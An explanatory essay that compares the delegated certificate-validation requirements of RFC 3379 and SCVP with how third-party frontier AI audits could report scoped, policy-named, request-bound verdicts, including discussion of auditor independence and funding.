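# Signed, request-bound verdicts for third-party AI audits: what delegated certificate validation can and cannot lend

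## What certificate validation and AI auditing are

Certificate validation is the check a computer makes before it relies on a digital certificate, a small signed file that records who holds a particular cryptographic key. Browsers and mail programs run this check all the time. A device can also have a server run the check and return an answer.

A third-party audit of an AI company has a similar structure. An outside organisation examines the company's systems and safety practices and reports a conclusion to people who cannot repeat the examination. In both settings, a verdict is the stated answer to one defined question, and a relying party is anyone who acts on that answer without repeating the check.

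Internet engineers specified in 2002 what a validation server's answer must contain. AI auditing is much younger and has no settled form for its results. We can therefore compare AI audits against the older rules, though the engineers wrote those rules for a far simpler kind of question.

### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. If someone changes one figure in a contract, the hash changes too, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same document.

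A digital signature depends on two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US standards institute NIST publishes for federal agencies, describes the procedure. The signer's software commonly hashes the message first, then computes the signature from the hash and the private key. The recipient's software hashes the message again and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If the check succeeds, nobody has altered the message since it was signed, and the signature came from the holder of the private key. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed.

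A digital signature is unreliable if the private key leaks or if the signature scheme has a mathematical weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme, though the attack affects no system in production. Even a sound signature proves only who made a statement, not whether the statement is true.

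A nonce is a value that a program uses only once. Suppose an attacker records a server's signed answer, "this certificate is valid", on Monday and replays it on Friday, after the issuer has withdrawn the certificate. The answer is out of date, but its signature still verifies because the server did sign it. If the client sends a fresh random number with every question and the server has to include that number in its signed answer, the client rejects Monday's recording because it contains the wrong number. Random numbers are the simplest choice, but NIST's glossary entry for *nonce* also allows timestamps, sequence numbers or a combination of these.

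### Checking a signed message

Suppose Maria receives a signed email from Ben. Her mail program needs Ben's public key to check the signature. An attacker could send her a different public key under Ben's name, and the attacker's signature would then pass as Ben's. *S/MIME 4.0 Certificate Handling* (Schaad, 2019), part of the specification for secure email, therefore requires a mail program to verify that a public key is valid before using it. The program does this with certificates.

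*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008) describes a public key certificate as a data structure that ties a public key to a subject, here Ben. A certification authority, an organisation that issues certificates, signs it. The authority may have made Ben prove that he holds the matching private key, or it may have only accepted his assertion that he does.

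Maria's program now has to check the authority's signature, which requires the authority's public key. The program comes with only a limited number of such keys. If it lacks the key of Ben's authority, it looks for a second certificate, in which another authority vouches for the first, and so on until it reaches a key it already holds. That key is the trust anchor, and the certificates leading to it form a chain, or certification path. The program accepts the trust anchor without further proof because somebody, perhaps the software's maker or Maria's employer, installed it.

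Even in a valid chain, a certificate may be out of date. Each certificate's signed contents include an expiry date. An authority may also have to withdraw, or revoke, a certificate before that date, for example because Ben changes his name, leaves the company, or finds that someone has stolen his private key. In the method Cooper sets out, the authority regularly publishes a signed, time-stamped list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, perhaps every hour or every week. Maria's program fetches a suitably recent list and looks for the serial number of Ben's certificate. The authority doesn't list newly revoked certificates until the next update, so with a weekly list, a certificate whose key was stolen could pass the check for days. Some authorities instead answer online queries about individual certificates.

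If every step succeeds, Maria knows that the key belongs to Ben and that the message came from whoever holds it. The steps don't check whether Ben's invoice is correct. Programs can settle these two narrow questions mechanically. Cooper allows them to use different procedures but requires them all to derive the same results.

### Handing the check to a server

A mail program can leave all this work to a server. *Delegated Path Validation and Delegated Path Discovery Protocol Requirements* (RFC 3379; Pinkas and Housley, 2002) sets out what any protocol for doing so should provide. It is an informational memo, not an internet standard.

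The first reason for delegating validation was that the telephones and handheld organisers of 2002 often lacked the memory and processing power to build and check a certificate chain. The second was speed. Sending one certificate to a server and reading its reply can take much less time than fetching several certificates and revocation lists, and a slow processor can take a while to verify even a chain it already has.

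Companies have a different motive for delegating validation, even where every machine could do the work itself. A central server lets a company apply the same rules across all its computers and keep records of the checks in one place. Pinkas and Housley call such a set of rules a validation policy. It specifies which trust anchors are accepted and where revocation information must come from, and it can add conditions on the certificate itself, such as requiring an email address.

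A client that delegates the whole check must trust the server as much as its own validation software. If the server returns only the word "valid", the client cannot detect whether the server made a mistake or applied laxer rules than the client expected.

Pinkas and Housley also describe a more cautious arrangement, in which the server only gathers the certificates and revocation data and the client does the checking. Because the issuers have signed those items, the client does not need to trust the server any more than it would trust the public stores that hold them. The client still depends on the server to send the latest information the server has.

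### What counts as a frontier AI audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest definition of an AI audit so far in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In such an audit, an independent third party uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

In that definition, "verify" means to confirm whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. "Evaluate" means to measure or analyse the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. "Frontier" covers general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A "developer" is a company that trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. A bank that only builds a customer service tool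 on another company's model is not a developer.

An audit in this sense covers more than a single evaluation. A tester might measure how much a model helps a user carry out a cyberattack. The result applies only to that model, in that configuration, on those tasks. It doesn't show whether thieves could copy the model from the company's servers, whether staff are using a more capable version internally, or whether managers followed their own rules when they approved the release. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat such a partial examination as if it settled the overall risk. In one of their hypothetical audit conclusions, by contrast, the auditor has both reproduced the company's internal capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

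An audit also differs from a developer's own report. Leading developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Their writers know the system better than any outsider, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and to the tendency of close-knit teams to explain warnings away. Outside testers often contribute to system cards, but the developer decides how to describe their work and sometimes does not name them. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules".

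Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. This is some evidence that third-party testing helps, but it does not yet show that full audits work. According to the paper, frontier AI auditing as it defines the term did not exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and they rarely had more than a few weeks. The closest example was a review by the evaluation organisation METR of a risk report from the AI company Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

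The definition is thus a goal set by people who want such audits to exist, and some of them have an interest in the outcome. Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes external auditing but does not carry out audits. According to Kahn, its funders include a specialised AI insurer, which could use audits to check whether companies meet its standards. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI systems and could expect more work. These interests do not make the definition a bad one. It is more demanding than anything the industry now does, and most real cases will meet only part of it.

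In an AI audit, the developer makes the system and holds the evidence, and the auditor examines it and gives a verdict. The relying parties are business customers, government agencies, investors, insurers and members of the public. They are in much the same position as the client that receives only the word "valid". They mostly can't use the more cautious arrangement, in which a server hands over the evidence and the client checks it, because much of the audit evidence is confidential and takes an expert to interpret.

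### Three rules to compare

Pinkas and Housley wrote many requirements for validation servers. Three of them bear directly on how an auditor reports.

The first is to bind the answer to the request. A server can include a hash of the client's request in its response so that the client can confirm the response answers that request. In an audit, the request is the written scope, which states the system to examine and the question to answer about it.

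The second is to name the rules used. If a client does not specify a validation policy, the response must identify the one the server applied. The counterpart in an AI audit is the audit criteria, meaning the standards, tests and thresholds the auditor uses to judge a system or company.

The third is to keep "not valid" apart from "undetermined". The required statuses distinguish a certificate that fails the policy from one whose validity the server could not establish. An auditor may likewise examine a question and be unable to answer it, and it would be wrong to read that result as a pass or a fail.

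No one appears to have proposed applying these rules as a set to AI audits. Pinkas and Housley wrote only about certificates. Brundage and colleagues look for lessons in consumer product testing, aviation, penetration testing (attacks that a company commissions on its own computers) and financial auditing, but not in certificate validation. The comparison therefore has to be justified by how well the details match.

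### Who chooses and pays the auditor

One mismatch is that the client, or the company that manages it, chooses its own validation server and can switch to another if it loses confidence in the first. Ben may have picked the authority that issued his certificate, but he has no say in which server checks it for Maria.

AI developers usually choose whether to be audited and negotiate the terms in confidential contracts, so they can influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the assessor may publish. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. But signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

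Funding adds to the problem because assessment organisations rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the AI companies. Making the fee independent of the result, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor may still hope for the next contract. Even an auditor that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to examine the next model. Other professions limit financial dependence by capping what an auditor can earn from any one client, typically at 10% or 15% of its annual fees. With so few frontier developers, a specialist AI auditor would struggle to stay under such a cap.

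Insurers could pay for audits instead, regulators could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these options because they find little evidence on how well they work, except for an experiment with pollution auditors in India. They ask for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

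Better reporting would not remove this conflict of interest, because an auditor could follow all three rules and still answer a question the developer had framed to suit itself. But if the report reproduced the question exactly, relying parties could at least see how narrow it was.

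## RFC 3379: what a validation server must put in its answer

RFC stands for Request for Comments, the numbered document series of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. RFC 3379 lists requirements rather than defining a protocol. It defines no message format, so a client and a server written by different programmers could both follow it and still be unable to communicate. Pinkas and Housley write "MUST" in capitals for an absolute requirement and "MAY" for an option.

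Most of the rules are in section 4.1 of RFC 3379. For example, suppose Maria's employer runs a validation server. Her mail program sends the server Ben's certificate and names the company's validation policy.

### Binding the answer to the request

The response must identify the certificate it is about. A client can send the whole certificate or only a reference to it, such as the issuing authority's name, the serial number and a hash of the certificate. If the client sends a reference, the server must obtain the certificate and check that it matches the reference. The hash matters because someone who steals the authority's private key could issue a second certificate with the same issuer name and serial number, but its hash would differ.

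A request also includes parameters such as the policy to apply and the date to check for. RFC 3379 therefore requires the server to bind its response to the request, so that the client can be sure the server took every parameter into account. The server can do this, for example, by including a hash of the request in its response.

Suppose an attacker intercepts the request from Maria's program and replaces the company's policy with one that ignores revocation. The server correctly answers the altered request and signs "valid". Maria's program then computes the hash of the request it sent, finds a different hash in the response and rejects the answer.

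The hash shows which request the server received, but not whether the server followed it. A server with a bug that made it ignore the policy field could still return a correct hash. The hash therefore can't fully achieve the purpose that RFC 3379 gives for the rule, and the client has to trust the server to follow the request.

### Answers shown without their request

A hash of the request is useless to someone who has never seen the request. Suppose Maria forwards the server's response to an accountant, who has to decide whether to pay Ben's invoice. The accountant has no request to compare the hash with.

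For such cases Pinkas and Housley require a self-contained response, which the server can produce by repeating the important components of the request. They don't define which components are important, though the policy surely should be one. The server has to name the policy only if the client did not. If Maria's program named one, the accountant could not tell from a response containing only a hash which rules the server applied.

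Binding and self-containment became separate rules over successive drafts. In their January 2002 draft, Pinkas and Housley wanted the server to copy into the response every parameter needed to prove that the response conformed to the request. By April, they accepted either copied components or a hash. The final memo suggests the hash for the client, which still has its request, and the copied components for everyone else.

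### Replays and clocks

The protocol must also prevent replays of old answers without relying on synchronized clocks. A timestamp would let Maria's program reject Monday's answer on Friday, but only if the program's clock is right. A phone that has lost its clock setting could accept the old answer as fresh.

The request hash alone does not solve this. If the program sends the same request on Monday and on Friday, the hashes are identical, so Monday's answer also matches Friday's request. Adding a nonce makes each request different, so the program can use the hash to detect the old answer too. Pinkas and Housley leave the choice of method open. *Delegated Path Validation and Delegated Path Discovery Protocols* (Pinkas, 2001), an earlier draft of an actual protocol, included a nonce for clients that have no clock.

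### The date an answer applies to

A client can ask whether a certificate was valid at some earlier time, and the server must then obtain the revocation information for that time. This is useful for signed email, which people often read days after the sender signed it, but choosing the right time to ask about is hard.

Suppose a thief copies Ben's private key on Monday and signs an email with it that afternoon. Ben notices and reports the theft on Tuesday, and the authority publishes the revocation on Wednesday. If Maria's program requests the certificate's status for Monday afternoon, it may well receive the answer "valid", because nobody had revoked the certificate by then.

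Pinkas and Housley advise the client to adjust the time in its request to allow for these delays. The January 2002 draft made the allowance part of the policy, as a "cautionary period" between the use of the key and the check. Neither version helps someone who has to rely on a key at once. Even a correct answer of "valid" therefore shows only what the authority had published, not that the key was safe.

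### Proving the result to someone else

Pinkas and Housley distinguish between convincing the client and convincing a third party. To convince the client, the server only has to authenticate its response, so that the client can confirm which server sent it. The two could do this with a shared secret key. A shared key would not satisfy the accountant, because Maria's program also holds it and could have made up the response. The server must therefore sign the response with a private key that only it holds.

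The signature helps only if the accountant trusts the server that signed the answer. In the memo's security section, Pinkas and Housley warn that a positive answer that satisfies one client will not necessarily convince another, which may trust a different server or prefer to do the check itself.

The client can ask for the evidence behind an answer, so that people who don't trust the server can check it. This evidence might be the certificate chain and the revocation data, or a response from a second server. The server must supply it on request if the certificate is valid, but may leave it out if the certificate is invalid or the server could not decide. A favourable answer is therefore easier to check than an unfavourable one. If the server wrongly reports Ben's certificate as invalid, it must give a reason, but these rules don't entitle Maria to see the evidence. Sometimes the server would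 have little to send, for instance when it could not build a chain, but a revoked certificate appears on a signed list that the server could pass on.

Evidence can be bulky, so Pinkas's July 2001 design put only a hash of it in the signed response and sent the evidence itself alongside. The accountant could file the short signed response and later use the hash to check that the evidence was unchanged. A server could then repeat the validation on the same data.

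The server that signs the answer may not have done the validation itself. A server behind a firewall may be unable to fetch everything it needs, and RFC 3379 allows it to use other validation servers without the client's knowledge. The accountant who trusts the company's server is then also trusting its choice of other servers.

### Which rules the server applied

One validation policy might require an online query about Ben's certificate and full revocation lists for the authorities above him. Another might accept whatever revocation data the server can find, and a third may require none. The same certificate can pass one policy and fail another on the same day, so "valid" means little without the name of the policy.

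Pinkas and Housley expected most clients either to refer to an existing policy or to accept the server's default. If the client names a policy the server doesn't support, the server must return an error rather than apply the nearest policy it has. Pinkas and Housley added this rule in the February 2002 draft. If the client names no policy, the server must state which one it used.

The client then has to decide whether that policy suits its purpose. Pinkas made this check compulsory ("MUST") in the November 2001 draft, which he wrote alone, but in the final memo the client only "ought to" make it. That is a weak safeguard, because a client that ignores the policy name gains nothing from receiving it.

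Clients refer to policies by name because the full rules can be long and easy to get wrong. A badly set parameter can make validation insecure, so the drafts favoured policies that security administrators had prepared in advance. The IETF's *Current Meeting Report* (2001) records Pinkas's presentation of this design at a working group meeting in Salt Lake City. Keeping the rules out of the messages made requests and responses simple enough for small devices. At the same meeting, Steve Hanna of Sun, whose company had written validation software, reported that the task was very complex and argued that fewer developers should have to program it.

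### Naming a policy by its hash

A name is weak because someone can change the rules behind it. If an administrator deleted the company policy's requirement for fresh revocation data but kept the name, the server's answers would look the same as before.

Pinkas proposed a remedy for this in a July 2001 draft, where a reference to a policy always consists of an identifier (a registered number or name) and a hash of the policy's definition. An administrator who has approved a policy puts both values into Maria's mail program, which sends them with each request. The server puts the identifier and hash of the policy it used into the signed part of its response. If anyone has edited the definition, its hash no longer matches the approved one.

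The reference can also include an address for the definition. Years later, an investigator with only the signed response could fetch the definition, compute its hash and confirm that it was the version the server had referenced.

*Certificate Validation Protocol* (Pinkas, 2002) kept this scheme and allowed people to write a policy in any kind of language, "natural or not". The hash can therefore cover ordinary prose, which is how AI audit criteria are usually written. However, a changed hash does not show whether someone corrected a spelling mistake or deleted a safety requirement. Nor does the hash ensure that two people interpret the same sentence in the same way.

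RFC 3379 does not require a policy hash, so a server that gives only the policy's name complies, even if someone changed the policy's contents the day before.

### Three statuses or four

It is tempting to summarise the possible results as valid, not valid and undetermined. One of the drafts did have such a list, but the RFC has four statuses:

- The certificate is valid according to the policy.
- The certificate is not valid according to the policy.
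- The validity of the certificate is unknown according to the policy.
- The server could not determine the validity because of an error.

"Unknown" and "error" both leave Maria without a yes or no. "Unknown" means the server applied the policy but could not reach an answer. An error means something went wrong with the request or the server, and Maria's program may get an answer if it corrects the request or tries again.

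The July 2001 draft also had four statuses, but different ones: valid, invalid, conditionally valid and unknown. "Conditionally valid" meant the server had built a chain but lacked some revocation information, or an authority had temporarily suspended one of the certificates. The server would then indicate when to try again. "Unknown" meant the server could not build a chain or could not obtain the certificate. Errors had separate codes.

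The three-part list dates from an October 2001 draft, *Delegated Signature Validation Delegated Path Validation and Delegated Path Discovery Protocol Requirements* (Pinkas, 2001), which listed the possible results for a certificate as valid, invalid and "cannot determine". The same draft listed four results for a signed document, with a separate "not yet valid" for missing revocation information. The November draft left out signed documents and kept the three results for certificates. By January 2002 there were four again, with "not yet valid" now covering such cases as a suspended certificate.

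The changes matter most when information is missing. Suppose the server has built a chain from Ben's certificate to a trust anchor, but the policy requires the authority's revocation list, which is offline. The table shows how each text classifies Ben's certificate and one for which the server cannot build a chain.

| Text | Possible results | Revocation data missing | No chain can be built |
|---|---|---|---|
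| Pinkas, July 2001 | Valid, invalid, conditionally valid, unknown | Conditionally valid | Unknown |
| Pinkas, November 2001 draft | Valid, invalid, cannot determine | Probably "cannot determine" (an inference, as the draft does not cover this case) | Cannot determine |
| Pinkas and Housley, RFC 3379, September 2002 | Valid, not valid, unknown, error | Not valid | Not valid |

Ben's certificate is the same in every row. In July 2001 the server would have given it qualified approval, but under the RFC the server must reject it. The January 2002 draft fell between the two, explicitly placing both kinds of missing information under "cannot determine". The RFC's stricter treatment was in place by the April draft.

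### Why missing information counts as invalid

Pinkas and Housley do not explain the change, but there is a good security argument for it. A thief who has Ben's key may also be able to block access to the revocation list. If the server answered "conditionally valid", a carelessly written mail program might treat this as "valid" and accept the thief's email. The thief gains nothing by blocking the list if the server answers "not valid" instead.

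The drawback is that an ordinary breakdown looks like a bad certificate. If Ben's authority has a server fault when Maria receives his invoice, her program gets the same status as if Ben's key had been stolen. The program needs the reason for the rejection to tell the two apart, but the RFC is inconsistent about whether the server must give one. In the passage on missing revocation data, the server "MAY" give further information about the reason, but in the passage on statuses, it must give a reason whenever it reports a certificate as not valid. The reasons listed there don't include missing revocation data, though the list is open and a protocol could add it.

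Even more oddly, RFC 3379 classifies a certificate as "not valid" when the server "cannot determine the validity of the certificate" because it cannot build a chain. A mail program should probably refuse the certificate whether it is labeled invalid or undetermined, because the server can't always distinguish a failure to find one of the certificates in the chain from an issuing authority that a fraudster invented.

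Since both cases count as "not valid", it is hard to see what "unknown" still covers, and the RFC gives no example. Pinkas seems to have been unhappy with the result. According to the IETF's document history, he and Housley posted their last draft on 15 May 2002, and the IETF's steering group approved it on 25 July. In June, Pinkas published his own protocol, in which a certificate without a chain was "unknown" again. Missing revocation data still made a certificate "not valid", but he added it to the list of reasons.

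The RFC is therefore a better model for having a separate "unknown" answer than for deciding when to use it. A mail program can reject whatever it can't confirm, because Maria can still telephone Ben. But an auditor who reported that a company had failed a test, when the evidence was only missing, would be making a false statement about the company.

### Errors without a signature

Pinkas and Housley exempt errors, such as a badly formatted request or an unknown policy, from the rules on authentication and signing. In the July 2001 protocol, an error response is only a short code, such as "internal error" or "try again later", with no signed part.

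Anyone who can alter the traffic between Maria's program and the server can write such a message. Including the request hash would not prevent this, since an attacker who has seen the request can compute the hash. The attacker still can't forge a "valid" answer without the server's private key, but can hide a "not valid" answer.

Suppose Ben's authority has revoked his certificate after a theft. The server signs "not valid", but the thief intercepts this response and substitutes an unsigned "try again later". The RFC has no rule for how Maria's program should handle errors, so the outcome depends on the program. The thief causes only a delay if it holds the email until it receives a signed answer, but succeeds if it assumes the server is down and accepts the email with a warning.

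A forged "unknown policy" error might do subtler damage, since it could lead Maria's program to repeat the request without naming a policy. The server would then apply its default policy, which might be laxer. The second answer would be genuine and would name the default policy, so the program could still catch the substitution by checking the name.

Signing error messages would let the client distinguish a real error from a forged one, though an attacker in this position could still block every response. RFC 3379 gives no reason for the exemption. One plausible reason is that signing takes computing power, so an attacker could overload a server that signed a reply to every malformed message.

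The exemption also makes the difference between "unknown" and "error" matter in practice. Because the server signs "unknown", Maria can later prove that it examined the certificate and could not decide. An unsigned error could have come from anybody, so it is not evidence that the server examined the certificate.

### Turning the list into a protocol

Engineers still had to turn these requirements into messages, which left room for interpretation. Pinkas (2003) described the last version of his own attempt, *Certificate Validation Protocol*, as in accordance with RFC 3379, but it has three statuses and handles errors separately. The server puts a hash of all the request's parameters in its response, as the RFC suggests. To guard against replays, however, a client with an accurate clock can rely on the time of the response, and only other clients need a nonce. The client can also ask for an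 unsigned answer. The draft expired without becoming a standard.

The working group continued with a rival protocol, SCVP, and used the RFC as a numbered checklist for it. Under requirement 14, a server had to be able to copy text from the request into the response, such as a note of why the client was asking. In January 2006 Tim Polk, who was checking SCVP against the list, found that it met this requirement poorly and proposed a field of up to 256 characters. Peter Sylvester objected that the requirement came from a request of his that had apparently been misunderstood. He had wanted the messages to identify who was asking and who was answering. Housley (2006) replied in *Re*, an email to the group's mailing list, that he did not remember the requirement's origins. He wrote that the group had to meet the requirements as documented or change them, "which is more work at this point".

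## SCVP: the same requirements as a working protocol

The working group completed *Server-Based Certificate Validation Protocol (SCVP)* (Freeman, Housley and colleagues, 2007) in December 2007, turning the requirements of RFC 3379 into messages with named fields. The IETF lists the document, RFC 5055, as a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of internet standard. According to Freeman and colleagues, SCVP meets all the mandatory requirements. It also settles some questions that RFC 3379 left open, but it has no status called "unknown".

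### One request and its answer

On Friday morning Maria opens an email that Ben signed on Monday afternoon. Her program sends a request to the company's server. The table gives SCVP's names for the main fields and what the program puts in them.

| Field in the request | Content |
|---|---|
| queriedCerts | Ben's certificate, or a reference to it that includes a hash |
| checks | Build a chain to a trust anchor, validate it and check for revocation |
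| validationPolicy | The identifier of the company's policy |
| validationTime | Wednesday afternoon, two days after Ben signed, to allow for a late revocation |
| responseFlags | An instruction to send a fresh answer, not a stored one |
| requestNonce | A new random value |

SCVP defines three checks for ordinary certificates. The server can build a chain without validating it, build and validate it, or build it, validate it and check for revocation. If Maria's program asked only for the second check, a revoked certificate could pass. The server may do more than the client asks, but it can't report the extra checks in a successful response, so the program wouldn't know whether the server had checked for revocation.

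The client must name a policy in every request. It can name the server's default policy, which has its own identifier, but each server chooses the trust anchors and other values for that default. If the server can't use the policy the client names, it must return an error.

The server does the work and signs a response:

| Field in the response | Content |
|---|---|
| requestRef | A hash of the request, or a full copy if the client asked for one |
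| respNonce | The random value from the request |
| respValidationPolicy | The policy the server applied |
| serverConfigurationID | A version number for the server's settings |
| producedAt | Friday morning, when the server generated the response |
| replyValTime | Wednesday afternoon, the time at which the information was correct |
| nextUpdate | When the server expects newer information about the certificate |

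The response also contains the result, in several status codes.

Unlike RFC 3379, SCVP requires every successful response to include the policy, even when the client named it, so the accountant who reads a forwarded response at least sees an identifier.

The two dates also matter to the accountant, who might otherwise take a response from Friday as proof that the certificate was valid on Friday. Maria's program should compare replyValTime with the time it requested, because RFC 5055 is inconsistent about servers that lack the necessary historical records. One passage requires them to return an error, while another allows them to return information for a later time instead.

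Freeman and colleagues require the client to verify that the response matches its request, but this check doesn't detect a badly framed request. For example, certificates can carry identifiers for the practices an authority followed when issuing them, and a client can list the identifiers it accepts. Unless the client also sets a separate flag, the server may approve a chain that satisfies none of them. The hash still matches, because the server has correctly answered the request it received. Freeman and colleagues warn of this problem and advise clients to set the flag.

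### Three layers of status

A successful response in SCVP is not necessarily good news about the certificate. It means that the server was able to carry out the request, and it may report that Ben's certificate is invalid. SCVP therefore gives the result in three layers:

- responseStatus covers the whole request. Codes from 10 upwards are errors, such as 10 for a server that is too busy and 50 for a policy it does not recognise.
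- replyStatus covers one certificate, since a client can ask about several at once.
- replyChecks covers each check on that certificate.

The next table shows how the layers combine when Maria's program asks for the check that includes revocation. The combinations follow from the codes' definitions, though Freeman and colleagues don't list them together.

| Situation | responseStatus | replyStatus | replyChecks |
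|---|---|---|---|
| The certificate passes | 0, processed | 0, success | 0, valid |
| The authority has revoked it | 0, processed | 6, not valid | 1, not valid |
| The authority has suspended it | 0, processed | 7, not valid now | Probably 1, not valid |
| Revocation data is missing | 0, processed | 7, not valid now | 2, 3 or 4, depending on the cause |
| The server is too busy | 10, error | None | None |

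None of the nine replyStatus codes means "unknown". A missing revocation list leads to code 7, which means the chain is not valid but a later query may succeed. The same code covers a suspended certificate and one that was not yet valid at the time in question. Code 7 resembles "conditionally valid" in Pinkas's July 2001 draft, but SCVP made the answer negative.

Only the third layer shows that revocation data was missing. Check value 2 means the server reached the source but received no data or stale data. Value 3 means a network error, and value 4 means the server built a valid chain but had no known source to consult. If Maria's mail program reads only replyStatus, it can't distinguish an outage from a suspension. An audit report would lose the same distinction if it gave an overall conclusion without the result of each test.

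Codes 3 and 4 come closest to the missing "unknown". The server uses code 3 when it has no historical data for the requested time, and code 4 when it can't find the certificate the client referred to, or finds one whose hash doesn't match. In both cases it leaves replyChecks empty, but SCVP still labels the result a failure.

Freeman and colleagues do not discuss the missing "unknown", but they do acknowledge one departure from RFC 3379, in the service that only gathers certificates for the client. SCVP doesn't distinguish a response with some of the requested revocation data from one with none. The working group discussed this and decided that it conformed to the intent of the requirements.

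### Reasons and evidence for a rejection

When a certificate fails, the server can list reasons in the validationErrors field. The list may be incomplete, and clients must not assume otherwise. Suppose Ben's certificate has expired and his authority has also revoked it after a theft. The server may report only "expired", and Maria might think Ben forgot to renew it. The eight reasons defined for basic validation also don't include missing revocation data, so the list can't make up for a mail program that ignores the check values.

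RFC 3379 made evidence optional for an unfavourable answer, but SCVP rules it out. The server always leaves the evidence field empty when the certificate fails, even if it holds a signed list that proves the revocation.

Code 8 means that the certificate passed every check but the server could not supply some of the evidence the client requested. SCVP classes this as a failure, and the server then sends none of the requested evidence, not even the items it has. A carelessly written client could reject a valid certificate because some evidence was unavailable.

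SCVP improves on RFC 3379 in two places. RFC 3379 exempted errors from signing, whereas an SCVP server should normally protect an error message if the client has authenticated itself. When a server has relied on other SCVP servers, the client can also ask for their responses, though support for that request is optional.

### Naming the policy or setting it out in full

By default, the response refers to the policy by its identifier and adds only the values that the client changed. This is enough for Maria's program, whose administrator knows what the identifier stands for, but the accountant may never have seen the policy.

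The client can instead ask for the policy "by value", and the server then fills in every field, including the validation algorithm, the trust anchors and the permitted uses of the key. According to Freeman and colleagues, a client needs this to show someone else that the server used a specific policy with all its parameters. If the client also asks for a full copy of the request, it can archive the request, the policy and the response as one object.

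Servers "SHOULD" support these two options but are not required to, and SCVP defines error codes for those that don't. A client could therefore comply with SCVP and still be unable to get a response that an outsider can interpret.

Even the full form may leave out part of the rules. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a policy under which the server also judges whether the certificate's holder is creditworthy. The response would repeat the transaction value that the client supplied as a parameter, but no standard field describes how the server judges creditworthiness. The reader would have to find the definition behind the identifier, and SCVP did not adopt Pinkas's proposal to include a hash of that definition. AI audit criteria depend on judgement more often than certificate rules do, so a list of parameters would leave out more.

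### A configuration number that never repeats

Every SCVP response includes a version number, serverConfigurationID, which partly substitutes for the policy hash. The server must change this number whenever it changes its list of policies and algorithms, the values of its default policy, its rules for authenticating clients or its tolerance for clock errors.

The server must assign a new configuration number even when it returns to an earlier configuration. Suppose the server runs configuration 7 in March. In April an administrator relaxes the default policy, which creates configuration 8, and in May she restores the March settings. The server must give the restored configuration a number it has never used, such as 9.

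Freeman and colleagues give no reason for this rule, but it makes the number useful as a historical record because each number belongs to one unbroken period. If the server could reuse 7, an investigator could not tell from the number whether an answer came from before or after the lax period.

The number does not show what changed. To find out, a client sends a separate policy request, and the server returns a signed and dated description of its settings together with the current number. The request has no field for an earlier configuration, so anyone who might need the April settings later should save the April description.

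The server's list of policies contains only their identifiers. On a literal reading, if an administrator rewrites the company's own policy but keeps its identifier, the list hasn't changed and the server can keep the same number. Pinkas's hash would have revealed the change.

### Cached answers

An SCVP server may store a signed answer and reuse it until new revocation information is due. This saves work and lets the server use its signing key less often. Clients accept cached answers unless they set a flag to refuse them.

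A cached answer can't contain the nonce from a new request, because the server signed it before that request arrived. SCVP therefore forbids a nonce in cached answers, which also omit the client's explanatory text. SCVP provides for the request hash only in fresh answers. Maria's program can still check which certificate, policy and time a cached answer refers to, but nothing ties that answer to her request.

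A program that sends only a nonce may still get a cached answer, because SCVP treats the nonce as a preference for a fresh one. To require a fresh answer, the program must also explicitly refuse cached ones, as Maria's does. A server that can't produce a fresh answer must then return an error.

A program that accepts cached answers has trouble detecting replays, because an answer that an attacker recorded and resent looks exactly like one the server reused. The program can set the earliest production date it will accept, but that protects it only if its clock is right, a dependence that RFC 3379 was meant to rule out.

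### Answers about past times

Maria's program asked on Friday whether Ben's certificate was valid on Wednesday. Suppose a thief had copied Ben's key on Monday, but Ben noticed late and his authority didn't publish the revocation until Thursday. A revocation notice can include an invalidity date, the date from which the authority considers the key unsafe, and in this notice it is Monday.

By Friday the server has the notice, but it must still answer as of Wednesday, when nobody had revoked the certificate, so it reports "valid". Freeman and colleagues warn about this case, writing that a check on a past date may help "to demonstrate due diligence" but does not necessarily give the most complete information.

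Like Pinkas and Housley, they suggest requesting validation as of a later time. The two-day allowance in Maria's request was too short, and no fixed allowance is always long enough. If the program had requested validation as of Friday, it would have found the revocation. Using a later time works for a recent email but not for an old contract, because the certificate may have expired in the meantime and would then fail validation for a harmless reason.

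### The US government's validator

Federal engineers had considered delegated validation before SCVP was ready. The Path Validation Working Group's *Functional Requirements for Path Validation Systems* (2004), a draft for US agencies, required a server to sign its responses and keep a log. Each log entry had to record the result as "verification or denial", with a reason for any denial. It did not have to record which policy the server had applied, although clients could request different policies.

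The best-documented use of SCVP began at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US government. GSA tested equipment for the smart cards that federal employees use to enter buildings and log in to computers. In June 2008 it proposed an SCVP server to help laboratories test card readers. GSA's *EPTWG Meeting Minutes* (2008) record that suppliers doubted adding SCVP to their readers would be profitable, because the federal card standard did not require it. One supplier asked how many agencies wanted such products.

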